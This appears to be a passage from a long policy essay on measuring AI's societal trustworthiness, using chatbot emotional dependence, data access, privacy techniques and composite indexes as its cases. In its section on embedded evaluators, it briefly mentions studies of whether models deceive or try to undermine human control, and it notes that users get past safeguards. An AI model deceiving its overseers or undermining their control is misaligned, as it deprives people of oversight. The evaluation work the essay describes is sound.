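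Kommerskollegium does not measure any of these harms, and it acknowledges that researchers still disagree about the size of effects such as filter bubbles. It also says that language models give broadly similar answers to everyone. That is out of date for chatbots that store information about their users, which are the ones most likely to foster dependence.

### AI risks in annual reports

Annual reports cover far more of the economy than the DSA does. UK companies must describe their principal risks in them, and auditors check that this part of the report is consistent with the accounts. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to examine 9,821 annual reports published from 2020 to early 2026 by 1,362 UK-listed companies.

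Software first searched for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot", and kept each match with two paragraphs on either side. This produced 24,189 passages. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled each passage according to whether the company used AI, described it as a risk, named a supplier or reported harm that AI had already caused. A passage could have several labels.

In a second stage, the model sorted the risks into ten categories and rated each passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive, based on how specific it was. An example of boilerplate is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". A moderate passage names a particular problem, such as new regulation. A substantive passage explains how the risk arises and gives concrete measures, such as £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with the EU AI Act.

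| Share of annual reports | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI | 19.8% | 36.8% | 65.5% |
| Describe the company's own use of AI | 13.8% | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Mention AI as a risk | 2.8% | 9.8% | 41.2% |
| Discuss AI risk in substantive terms | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.3% |

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of American companies mentioning AI risk in their annual filings grew from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024, and that many of the statements were generic.

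The share of reports with at least one detailed passage on AI risk is probably higher than the 4.3 per cent rated substantive. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its AI risk passages received, so a report with one detailed passage and four vague ones would not count as substantive.

Only one person checked the labels, reading 474 passages from 30 reports. The model found about 98 of the 101 passages about AI risk (97 per cent) and wrongly labelled about 20 others as risks, so 82 per cent of its risk labels were correct. Errors on this scale could inflate the 41.2 per cent somewhat, but they can't explain a fifteenfold rise. The finer labels were less reliable, with low agreement on the ten risk categories. All 30 reports came from large companies in 2023 and 2024, so the method may work less well on small companies or older reports.

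The model was worst at finding harm. It labelled 40 test passages as reports of harm, and all 40 labels were wrong. In the full collection, it found harm in only seven reports. Jaworski and Sutton read those passages themselves and confirmed incidents in four.

### What silence can mean

Four reports out of 9,821 would be wonderful news if companies always reported the harm their AI did. Suppose that 10 per cent of companies have had a harmful AI incident. If p is that share and d is the chance that a company with an incident discloses it, the probability that a silent company has had one is

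p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

This example assumes that AI has caused harm at 10 per cent of companies. If 90 per cent of affected companies disclose the harm, a company that reports none has about a 1 per cent chance of being affected, so its silence is reassuring. If only 2 per cent disclose it, the chance is 9.8 per cent, and we learn almost nothing from the company's silence. The lower disclosure rate is probably closer to the truth for annual reports, since Jaworski and Sutton think companies almost certainly report incidents elsewhere, which is why these reports mention almost no harm.

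A report that doesn't mention AI risk is just as hard to interpret. In 2025, 80 per cent of reports from energy companies did not mention AI as a risk, but only 21 per cent described using AI, so many of these companies may have had little to report. Among companies that run data infrastructure, 55 per cent of reports described using AI, yet 90 per cent mentioned no AI risk. Low use can't explain why so few mentioned a risk, although there were only 20 such reports. A company may not have noticed a risk, may consider it too small to mention, or may fear that a detailed account would alarm investors or help someone sue.

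Stock market rules also affect whether companies disclose AI risk. AI risk appeared in 58 per cent of reports from companies on London's Main Market and in 6 per cent of those from companies on AIM, which is for smaller companies and has lighter governance rules. A company that moved from AIM to the Main Market might start reporting AI risk without changing its use of AI.

Annual reports are written for shareholders, who mainly want to know what could hurt the business. If customers gave up time with friends to use a company's chatbot, the company could report the extra hours as growth.

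## The data a societal assessment needs and who holds it

To find out whether spending more time with a chatbot causes people to lose friends, an assessor would need the chatbot company's usage records and data on how often its customers saw their friends before and after they started using it. Different organisations hold these data, and none holds all of them. The table lists the main data a societal assessment of AI would need.

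| Data | Who holds it | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure by group, such as teenagers' weekly hours with chatbots | AI companies | Mostly as totals that companies choose to publish |
| Outcomes, such as income, health and friendships | Tax authorities, health agencies, schools, survey organisations | Approved researchers often can, but seldom with a link to AI use |
| Baselines from before people adopted AI | Statistical offices, long-running surveys | Yes, if somebody measured the right thing in time |
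| Which products rest on which models | Product makers, model developers, cloud companies | Rarely, though some companies name their suppliers |
| Links between one person's use of several providers | Only the user | Only if users hand over their records |
| Internal use of AI at AI companies | The companies | A few evaluators can, on negotiated terms |

Baselines are the most urgent data, because nobody can collect them later. Griefbots are still rare, so a survey of bereaved people this year could serve as a baseline for decades.

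Companies often lack data on outcomes even when they know a lot about how people use their AI. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) mentions promising gains in student performance from tools such as ChatGPT's study mode, but does not settle how to assess a learner's progress over time and not just on a final exam.

A map of the models behind each product would help predict which services could fail together. Services that use separate models could also fail together if those models share training data. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers on disclosure, scored OpenAI 0 in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* on disclosing how it acquired the training data for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had named only broad sources, such as the public internet and material from partners.

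### How much data it takes to rule out a harm

An assessor who checks n conversations and finds no case of some harm has not shown that the harm never happens. If it happens at rate p, the chance of finding no cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. The assessor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below 3/n. A flawless trial with 500 volunteers leaves open any rate up to 3/500, or 0.6 per cent.

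Ruling out a harm rate above one in a million takes about three million observations with no cases of the harm. Three companies that each checked a million conversations and found no cases could each rule out only rates above three in a million. If their products behaved alike, they could pool their results and rule out rates above one in a million. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, pooling would lower the upper limit from 300 cases a day to 100.

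The rule assumes that the assessor would recognise every case. If a classifier catches only half, the assessor needs six million conversations for the same assurance. The rule also assumes that observations are independent. If a harm depends on a trait of the person, such as a tendency to become attached, a million conversations from 10,000 people provide only 10,000 independent observations of it.

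Assessing harms that depend on someone's total use requires linking each person's records across companies, because adding up company figures doesn't show how much any one person uses. Imagine a town where 300 people each spend 90 minutes a day with one of three chatbots, 100 people per chatbot. In a second town, 100 people spend 90 minutes a day with each of the three. Every company would report 100 users at 90 minutes in both towns, but 100 people in the second town spend four and a half hours a day with chatbots, while nobody in the first spends more than 90 minutes.

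### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Independent researchers used to get much of their data about online platforms from free tools the companies provided. X withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A company that provides access voluntarily can withdraw it when the results become inconvenient.

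Article 40 of the DSA requires the same very large services that must publish risk assessments to provide access to data. One part covers publicly visible data, such as posts. That data is useful for studying a social network but nearly useless for studying a chatbot, where almost everything is private.

The other part covers private data. Researchers have been able to apply for it since the detailed rules took effect in October 2025. They apply to a national regulator and must show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest, can keep the data secure and need it to study a systemic risk in the EU. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a request. The company has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative.

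Enforcement has been slow. X was fined €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The European Commission accepted X's plan to comply only on 16 July 2026 and gave it six months to carry the plan out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). That deadline falls in January 2027, 13 months after the fine.

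The DSA also never defines "data". Annabell argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026) that platforms exploit this by reading the word narrowly, as predefined sets of anonymous totals. A table of session lengths would qualify under that reading, but it would not show whether someone spent three hours fixing a spreadsheet or explaining why they no longer call their sister.

Few chatbots come under Article 40 anyway. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes that ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the DSA has no category for very large AI services. If the Commission's classification covers only ChatGPT's search function, researchers may not get the conversations most relevant to emotional dependence. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that smaller services have fewer duties under the DSA. Article 40 does not apply to a companion chatbot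 with 20 million European users. It also does not require companies to give the same person the same code, so researchers with data from three companies would still have trouble telling the two towns apart.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Companies usually run their strongest models internally before releasing them to the public. The models' actions during this period can affect people outside the company, as happened with OpenAI's security evaluation in summer 2026.

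Evaluators got better terms for examining such work during 2026. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the results before METR published them. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with much the same internal tools as its own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can make them remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

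METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. But METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

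Readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust, but the visit did provide a check on the company's statements. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of this claim was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which was more likely too high than too low, but included a plausible chance that the true figure was above two.

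OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced work with four organisations on narrower terms. Two of them have described the conditions in detail:

- A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
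- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it takes no payment, that OpenAI can request redactions, and that it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

Both organisations can say publicly how these limits affected their work. Critics quoted in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, although its chief executive promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also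 says that there are no standards yet, and no settled way to fund the work.

Even unlimited access of this kind would provide only the data in the last row of the table. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are studying models and the companies that build them, not what happens to users. The same arrangement could also be used to study social effects. Public health researchers working inside a chatbot company could ask its staff which signs of dependence in users they had noticed but never counted.

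### Donated records and official statistics

Researchers can also get data directly from users instead of from the companies. EU data protection law gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, and the major chatbots let users download their conversations. In *data donation*, volunteers give these copies to researchers, often after deleting parts they want to keep private. One volunteer can donate records from three chatbots and also answer questions about friends and sleep, so this is the simplest way to compare a person's total chatbot use with such outcomes.

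The main weakness of data donation is that the people who volunteer may not represent all users. If 5 per cent of users are emotionally dependent but are half as likely as others to donate, they will make up only 2.6 per cent of donors. Donors also tend to be few, which makes rare harms hard to detect. If researchers found no cases of a harm among 3,000 donors, they could rule out only rates above one in 1,000. Donated conversations also often contain private information about other people who never agreed to share it.

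Statistical offices have better samples, and researchers can sometimes link survey answers to official records, as they did in the Danish chatbot study. An office could add a few questions on chatbot use to a survey that already covers friendship and health, which would cost far less than starting a new survey.

But even a large survey will include few people with a rare condition. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent is right, a survey of 20,000 ChatGPT users would include about 30 people with possible signs of heightened attachment, too few to compare regions or age groups. Official surveys also take months or years to produce results, by which time people may be using quite different chatbots.

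### An open research commons

Følstad and Brandtzaeg propose studying AI risk through an *open research commons*, in which researchers share questions, data, analyses and findings, and the wider community takes part. They argue that AI risks cross companies and borders, and that people may doubt assessments run only by researchers and AI experts. Broad participation could also create enough agreement about new risks for governments to act on.

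This would solve some practical problems. If teams in Norway and Brazil asked about loneliness in the same words, they could compare their answers. As a small example, the publication that Scott and Jahangir write for has built a public library of the DSA risk assessments and audits, which anyone can search across companies and years through an AI assistant. But all of those documents were already public, and most of the data in the table are not.

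Følstad and Brandtzaeg also hope that a commons would build public trust by showing that people are studying the risks. This part of their case is weaker, because visible research could reassure people before it had found anything, and if it found serious harm, trust ought to fall.

Privacy is the most serious objection to sharing the data themselves, since removing names does not make conversations anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of names. Reporters from the *New York Times* soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches, and people reveal far more to chatbots than to search engines.

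The data could also be misused. Others could use a collection of conversations in which users got past a model's safeguards to learn how to do the same, and a map of which hospitals depend on which model would help an attacker. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for keeping some safety information private.

The commercial reason deserves less weight, because companies have an interest in overstating it. Details of how a company trains its models may well be worth protecting, but a count of users who show signs of dependence would do little to help a rival build a better model. Publishing the count six months late would also remove most of any commercial value it had. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with contributors from several leading developers, say that research on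 managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property.

A commons can have rules about who may use what. Elinor Ostrom was best known for studying fisheries and pastures that communities managed this way, and Følstad and Brandtzaeg cite her work with Charlotte Hess on knowledge commons. Survey questions, methods and national totals could be open to everyone. Approved researchers could analyse individual records in a secure facility, as they already do with tax and health data in many countries. Instructions for attacks would stay private.

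### Combining records without revealing them

A secure facility needs a copy of everyone's records in one place, where a single breach could expose them all. *Secret sharing* avoids the need for that copy. Suppose three chatbot companies want to know how many people spend more than four hours a day with chatbots across their services combined, without showing anyone their records. They enlist three independent offices, perhaps a statistical agency, a university and a privacy regulator.

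For each user, each company picks two random numbers, then a third that makes the last four digits of the sum equal to the user's daily minutes. It sends one number to each office. The table shows this for someone who spends 90 minutes with each chatbot.

| | Office 1 | Office 2 | Office 3 | Last four digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 4,120 | 8,735 | 7,235 | 0090 |
| Chatbot B | 6,502 | 1,271 | 2,317 | 0090 |
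| Chatbot C | 380 | 5,946 | 3,764 | 0090 |
| Last four digits of each office's total | 1002 | 5952 | 3316 | 0270 |

Each office sees only random-looking numbers, but their totals combine to give the right answer, 270 minutes. In practice, the offices would keep this answer hidden, exchange more scrambled numbers to compare it with the 240-minute limit, and publish only how many people were above the limit.

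Adding is quick because each office can do it alone, but comparing is much slower because the offices have to exchange messages for every user. The protection depends on the offices staying independent, since all three together could reconstruct every record.

The companies also need a common code for each person, which they could make from a phone number and a secret key. If they used only the phone number, anyone could generate the codes for all possible numbers and look people up. Many people also sign up with different details on different services. If each account has an 80 per cent chance of using someone's main number, the chance that all three do is 0.8³, or 51 per cent, so the count could miss nearly half of the people it should include.

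Even a published count can give someone away. If a village's total rises from 4 to 5 in the week a new family arrives, the neighbours may guess why. *Differential privacy* deals with this by adding random noise, so that no result becomes much more or less likely because of one person's data. The usual noise for a count has a standard deviation of

√2 / ε

where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14. That makes no practical difference to a national count of 10,000, but a village's count becomes meaningless. To publish a new count every week for a year with the same overall protection, the offices would have to divide ε by 52 under the simplest method, which raises the standard deviation to about 735.

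The noise is worst for rare harms, where pooling is most valuable. If three million conversations contained no cases, the published count might be 12 or −9, and an assessor could no longer use the 3/n rule.

These methods can also answer only questions that somebody has thought to ask, because nobody reads the conversations and could come across a harm by chance. A system OpenAI has previewed has a similar limit. It analyses business customers' data without giving OpenAI staff access, and keeps only narrowly defined signs of abuse. It also covers only one provider, so it would not show how someone's use adds up across several. Secret sharing is better suited to tracking a known risk, such as total hours of use, while donated conversations or a secure facility are better suited to looking for new risks.

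### People missing from the data

Almost all of these sources leave out some of the people most at risk. Company records can omit teenagers and users of open models, and household surveys usually miss people who live in care homes, are in prison or have no fixed address. Yet a care home resident with few visitors may be an especially keen user of a companion chatbot.

People who do not use AI but feel its effects are even harder to find. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her boyfriend, he appears in the company's records only as she describes him. A heavy user's friend may appear in official statistics as a lonely person with no chatbot account, but nothing in the data connects that person to the heavy user.

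A survey could begin to fill this gap by asking people how much their closest friends and relatives use chatbots. Recruiting pairs of friends and interviewing both every year would be better, because people may not know how much time their friends spend with a chatbot. If 10 per cent of people started using a companion chatbot in a given year, independently of their friends, only one friend would have started in about 900 of 5,000 pairs. Researchers could ask the other friend whether the friendship had changed.

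## Combining the evidence into a judgement of trustworthiness

Even if a government collected every study of companion chatbots and filled most of the gaps in the data, it would still have to decide what question the studies should answer. "Does AI in this country deserve trust?" could be about the products, their combined effect on people, or the authorities whose job is to keep them safe.

### Three readings of societal trustworthiness

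On the *product reading*, the AI in a society is trustworthy if each system in it is. Judging this requires a test result for every product and its exposure, because 95 of 100 chatbots might pass a test of how they treat lonely users while the five that fail have 60 per cent of the users. The product reading works for harms that add up, such as garbled menus. It would miss any harm to a person who spends a total of four and a half hours a day with three chatbots that all passed.

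On the *whole-system reading*, trustworthiness belongs to all the AI systems together, including how they interact with one another and with people. The evidence would have to cover each person's total use of AI, outcomes such as friendships and jobs, failures that different products share, and some estimate of what would have happened without AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up under a UN resolution, argues in its preliminary report that evaluators must examine a deployed system with its tools, environment and users, and not the model alone. This would provide some of the evidence that the whole-system reading requires, but it still evaluates one system at a time.

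On the *oversight reading*, trustworthiness depends on whether institutions find problems and correct them. Relevant evidence includes how long a regulator takes to respond to the first signs of harm, whether it can obtain the data it needs, and whether companies behave differently after a fine. A society that suffered a serious harm but caught it within a year could do better on this reading than one that avoided harm only by luck. The panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, but little measurement of whether they work. Some have no measurement tools at all, and others have tools that measure only inputs.

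Different people need different readings of trustworthiness. A parent choosing an app wants to know about the product, while a parliament setting a regulator's budget wants to know about oversight. The whole-system reading is closest to what Følstad and Brandtzaeg asked, but it is the hardest to apply. Where nobody can measure the combined effect of AI, it makes sense to at least ask whether anyone would notice if it were bad.

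A useful judgement also has to name a harm, a group and a period. The statement "AI is trustworthy in Norway" is too vague to check, but researchers could in principle check whether chatbots reduced the time Norwegian teenagers spent with friends between 2026 and 2028. A survey of how much Norwegians trust AI would not settle either question.

### Emotional dependence as a test

The table shows one finding about emotional dependence from each of four kinds of evidence.

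| Evidence | Finding | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | A simulated parent predicted over-reliance at the expense of real social life | Imagined consequences, with no rate |
| Experiment | Relationship-seeking chatbots increased the wish for AI companionship but had no detectable effect on social health | 2,028 UK adults over four weeks |
| Usage records | About 0.15 per cent of users showed possible signs of heightened attachment | ChatGPT users in a given week |
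| Public posts | Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6 to 3.8 per cent of the total | One Reddit forum, January 2023 to April 2025 |

All four pieces of evidence are consistent with some people becoming attached to chatbots. The experiment is the strongest, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random. The foresight result adds little, since the risk was already well known.

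The percentages are compatible because they measure different things. Kirk and colleagues estimated that relationship-seeking AI leads one additional person in 23, or about 4.3 per cent, to want the AI more while liking it less. That is 29 times OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent, but OpenAI was looking for attachment that harmed the rest of a person's life, which is much more serious. Kirk's participants had also agreed to talk to an AI every weekday, while many ChatGPT users mostly want help with tasks such as writing an email.

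The Reddit figure is also compatible with OpenAI's. If 0.15 per cent of users are attached, and they are about 26 times as likely as other users to post, they will write 3.8 per cent of the posts. A difference that large seems quite possible, given how rarely people post about routine uses.

The panel writes that at least 24 per cent of US adults use chatbots for therapy and companionship, while Anthropic found an emotional or psychological purpose in only 2.9 per cent of Claude conversations. The panel's figure is much higher, but it counts people, however rarely they use a chatbot in this way, rather than conversations. If 24 per cent of a chatbot's users devoted one conversation in eight to such purposes, and everyone used it equally often, these would make up 3 per cent of all conversations, close to Anthropic's figure.

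The disagreement about loneliness is harder to explain. One trial found that daily sessions with an AI companion made people less lonely, and another found that people became less lonely after giving up AI assistants. Both findings could be right, because the first trial measured feelings soon after a conversation and the second mostly involved people who used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Neither trial lasted long enough to show which effect would be larger over several years.

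Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also call the evidence on AI companions mixed. They think the effects depend on the user, the chatbot's design and how people use it. They cite studies suggesting that people with existing vulnerabilities use AI more heavily, which may partly explain why heavy users do worse.

The verdict therefore depends on whether the question is about individual products or the whole system. There is good reason to worry about certain product designs, but the whole system can't be judged yet because nobody has compared friendship across a population with and without chatbots. Oversight looks weak so far, since most outside researchers can't see private conversations and incident-reporting laws rarely cover dependence. Averaging these findings into a verdict of "moderately trustworthy" would treat the missing population comparison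 as a middling result.

### Measuring how well a society could cope

A government that cannot yet measure a harm may still be able to measure how well prepared it is. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, adapt a method that governments and researchers use for natural disasters and other shocks. The method relies on *indicators*, measurable quantities that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. The framework sorts them into three groups:

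- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on online banking.
- **Coping capacity** covers what helps people respond and recover immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

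Gandhi and colleagues chose indicators for two risks, AI-assisted cyber-attacks and AI-assisted chemical or biological attacks, and tried them out on Australia using public data. Some results pointed in opposite directions. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, placed Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity in 2024, but the Australian government's figures for that year showed only 15 per cent of government entities met the required security practices.

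The team did not attempt an overall score for Australia. Their main difficulty was the lack of a baseline. Australia has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in OECD countries, but nobody has worked out how many beds would be enough for an AI-assisted biological attack. Many of the sources were rankings, which could show only whether Australia was ahead of other countries.

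An overall score would have had other problems too. The same perfect mark for risk communication appears under both coping and adaptive capacity, so a simple total would count it twice. Another entry, a B-minus for a national health plan, is attributed to "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's model, which is a slightly awkward source for an assessment of a country's readiness for AI.

The trial was useful even without a score because it suggested steps a minister could act on. Australia could improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains, screen purchases of dangerous materials, train more people for chemical and biological emergencies, and follow its own cybersecurity rules more closely.

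Gandhi and colleagues mention emotional dependence as a possible extension. A vulnerability indicator could be the share of people who have nobody to confide in, and an adaptive indicator could be whether a national survey tracks chatbot use. Coping capacity fits less well because it concerns what happens after a shock, and most friendships fade without a shock. It would suit an event such as the retirement of GPT-4o, which upset many attached users at the same time.

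A good result would not show that AI deserves trust, just as excellent hospitals do not show that a country's cars are safe. The framework is most relevant to the oversight reading, but even there it mainly records which resources and policies exist, not how well they would work against AI.

### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD.AI Index combines 28 indicators to assess how far member countries have carried out the OECD's recommendation on AI (OECD, 2026). The index's five components match five pieces of advice to governments, which include investing in research and preparing workers for changes in the labour market. To calculate the index, the OECD fills in missing values, converts the indicators to a common scale, and then weights and combines them.

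The index therefore measures whether governments are following the OECD's advice, not how AI is affecting their citizens. A country could do everything the OECD recommends while its teenagers lost touch with one another. Even a rising score should be interpreted carefully, because OECD guidance states that the indicators and data may change from year to year. The same guidance states that the index is "not intended as a country ranking". This is sensible, but it is difficult to stop people from ranking countries when their scores are published and comparable.

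### How the weights can decide the winner

A composite score usually has the form

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where each x is a country's score in one area, each w is the weight of that area, and the weights add up to 1. Consider two invented countries and their readiness for emotional dependence. In Northland, most people have close friends, but the government has no plans and collects no data. Many people in Southland are lonely, but it has regular surveys and a well-informed regulator. A high score for vulnerability here means that a country is *less* vulnerable.

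| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 90 | 50 |
| Coping capacity | 60 | 60 |
| Adaptive capacity | 30 | 65 |
| Total with equal weights | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| Total with weights of 25, 25 and 50 per cent | 52.5 | 60.0 |

Northland scores higher than Southland with equal weights, but the order reverses if adaptive capacity counts for half, with no change in either country. The difference between their totals is 40w₁ − 35w₃, where w₁ is the weight on vulnerability and w₃ is the weight on adaptive capacity, so Northland leads only if w₁ is more than seven-eighths of w₃.

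The ranking can change even with equal weights. Multiplying the scores and taking the cube root gives Northland 54.5 and Southland 58.0. This method penalises a very low score more heavily, so Northland's many friendships no longer make up for its lack of planning.

Equal weights are also a choice, even if they look neutral. An assessor who cares about the next year might reasonably emphasise vulnerability, because new policies take time to work, while one who cares about the next 20 years has more reason to emphasise adaptive capacity. Publishing the three separate scores and the range of weights for which each country leads would be more informative. Some tools already let users set their own weights, such as *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which compares national AI activity.

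Published indexes disagree at least as much as in this example. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared five indexes that governments use to judge their readiness for AI or digital technology. The average correlation between them was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it fell to 0.33 when he added two newer indexes. Estonia came 5th in the International Monetary Fund's index and 32nd in one by the news company Tortoise Media.

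Weights are only part of the explanation, because the indexes also cover different topics and countries. Even their measures of innovation and research had an average correlation of only 0.58. Levy Yeyati warns that governments may "invest for the index", for instance by publishing an impressive AI strategy that changes little. A score for emotional dependence could have the same effect if countries earned points for opening a helpline, regardless of whether calls were answered.

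### Two international expert reports

Experts can also weigh the evidence in words instead of adding up scores. Examples are the second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, and the preliminary report that the UN panel published in July.

More than 100 experts guided the Safety Report. Specialists review early drafts, then industry, civil society, and nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations comment. The writers decide which comments to accept, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, has final responsibility. The UN panel works by broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. The Safety Report concentrates on risks from the most capable general-purpose AI and now leaves out bias, privacy and environmental effects. The panel covers human rights, culture and development but not military uses.

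Bengio and colleagues, like the panel, describe the strength of evidence in words. They call the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media, for example, and "early-stage and mixed" for the psychological effects of AI companions. They also distinguish observed harm from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. The panel lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and how well governance instruments work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also defines some of its words numerically, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. Similar definitions would make AI assessments easier to check later.

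The reports give rather different impressions of chatbots and mental health. The panel includes "documented cases of serious harm including death" in a main finding, and describes court cases and a mother's testimony to the US Congress. Bengio and colleagues mention isolated cases reported in the media and find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. A detailed case can show how a conversation went wrong, and that may be enough to justify fixing the product. But estimating how many deaths would not have happened without chatbots requires a comparison, which neither report has.

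They also interpret the employment studies differently. The panel contrasts falling employment among young Americans in exposed occupations with near-zero effects in Denmark, and concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. This may be true, but the studies are weak evidence for it because the American one compares occupations, while the Danish one compares chatbot adopters with non-adopters. Bengio and colleagues separate overall employment, where studies from both countries found no effect, from employment of junior workers, where several studies found a decline. Their reading is more careful because it does not attribute a difference to national institutions when it may come from measuring different outcomes.

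When experts disagree about the future, a report helps most by explaining why. Bengio and colleagues trace much of the disagreement among economists about jobs to whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. Readers can then watch for evidence on those two points.

Both reports acknowledge limits on what can be judged about the system as a whole. The panel writes that the path from individual conversations to outcomes such as social cohesion is still poorly understood. This is in some tension with its confident statements elsewhere that AI is contributing to a gradual erosion of reliable information. Bengio and colleagues describe society-wide effects of weakened individual autonomy as highly speculative and say methods to measure them are lacking.

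When the UN report and the Safety Report agree, they should not count as two independent opinions. Bengio chairs one of the groups behind them and co-chairs the other, some other people are involved in both, and the UN report cites the Safety Report several times. This overlap is reasonable in a field with few specialists, but it means the reports could share a mistake.

### Acting early or waiting

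Both reports warn of an *evidence dilemma*. A government that acts before there is good evidence may adopt a useless or harmful policy, but one that waits may be too late to prevent damage. This problem is closely related to the Collingridge dilemma.

Acting early can be a mistake. The panel notes that banning children from all generative AI would also take away useful educational and medical tools, and would not protect adults. A ban could also stop researchers from learning whether chatbots help some lonely teenagers. But waiting can also do harm, because a teenager who spends several years without learning to make friends may not be able to catch up after the final study comes out.

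Some simple arithmetic shows how much certainty a government needs. Suppose a daily limit on companion chatbots would cost users the equivalent of €100 million a year in lost enjoyment. If chatbots really are displacing friendships, the limit would prevent €500 million of harm, and otherwise it would prevent none. If p is the probability that they are, the limit is worthwhile on average when

500p > 100, or p > 20 per cent.

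If one expert puts the probability at 30 per cent and another at 80, they disagree sharply, but both estimates support the limit. If their estimates were 5 and 50 per cent, better evidence could change the decision and would be worth paying for. The government could also introduce the limit in half of its regions first and compare them with the rest, which would protect some people early and show everyone whether the limit worked. This approach would be less suitable for a harm that spreads quickly or can't be reversed.

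### Resilience when nobody knows the odds

Sometimes experts cannot give even a rough probability. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* describes a 2026 guide written with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The guide proposes that governments focus less on predicting particular harms and more on *societal resilience*, a society's ability to absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. Governments would reduce weaknesses, stop damage from spreading, and stay able to change course as they learn more.

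One measure can reduce harm from many causes. A local choir or youth club would help lonely people whether their loneliness came from chatbots, long working hours or a house move, and nobody would have to prove which was the cause. Similarly, a hospital that can work for a day without its AI system is better prepared for a cyber-attack, a faulty update or a supplier's bankruptcy.

Resilience can't easily replace preventing harm, though. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but delays on roads and railways kept staff from getting to work and flights were still late. The hospital's backup plan might likewise rely on a pharmacy whose own AI system has failed. Bengio and colleagues, who give the airport example, also report that there is little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work for AI.

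A budget also forces a government to choose between kinds of resilience, because a measure that helps with one risk may do nothing for another. A youth club can help people who have lost touch with their friends, for example, but not a hospital during a cyber-attack. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they face a similar choice with their own framework, and that they need evidence of how likely and how severe the risks are to decide which ones it should cover.

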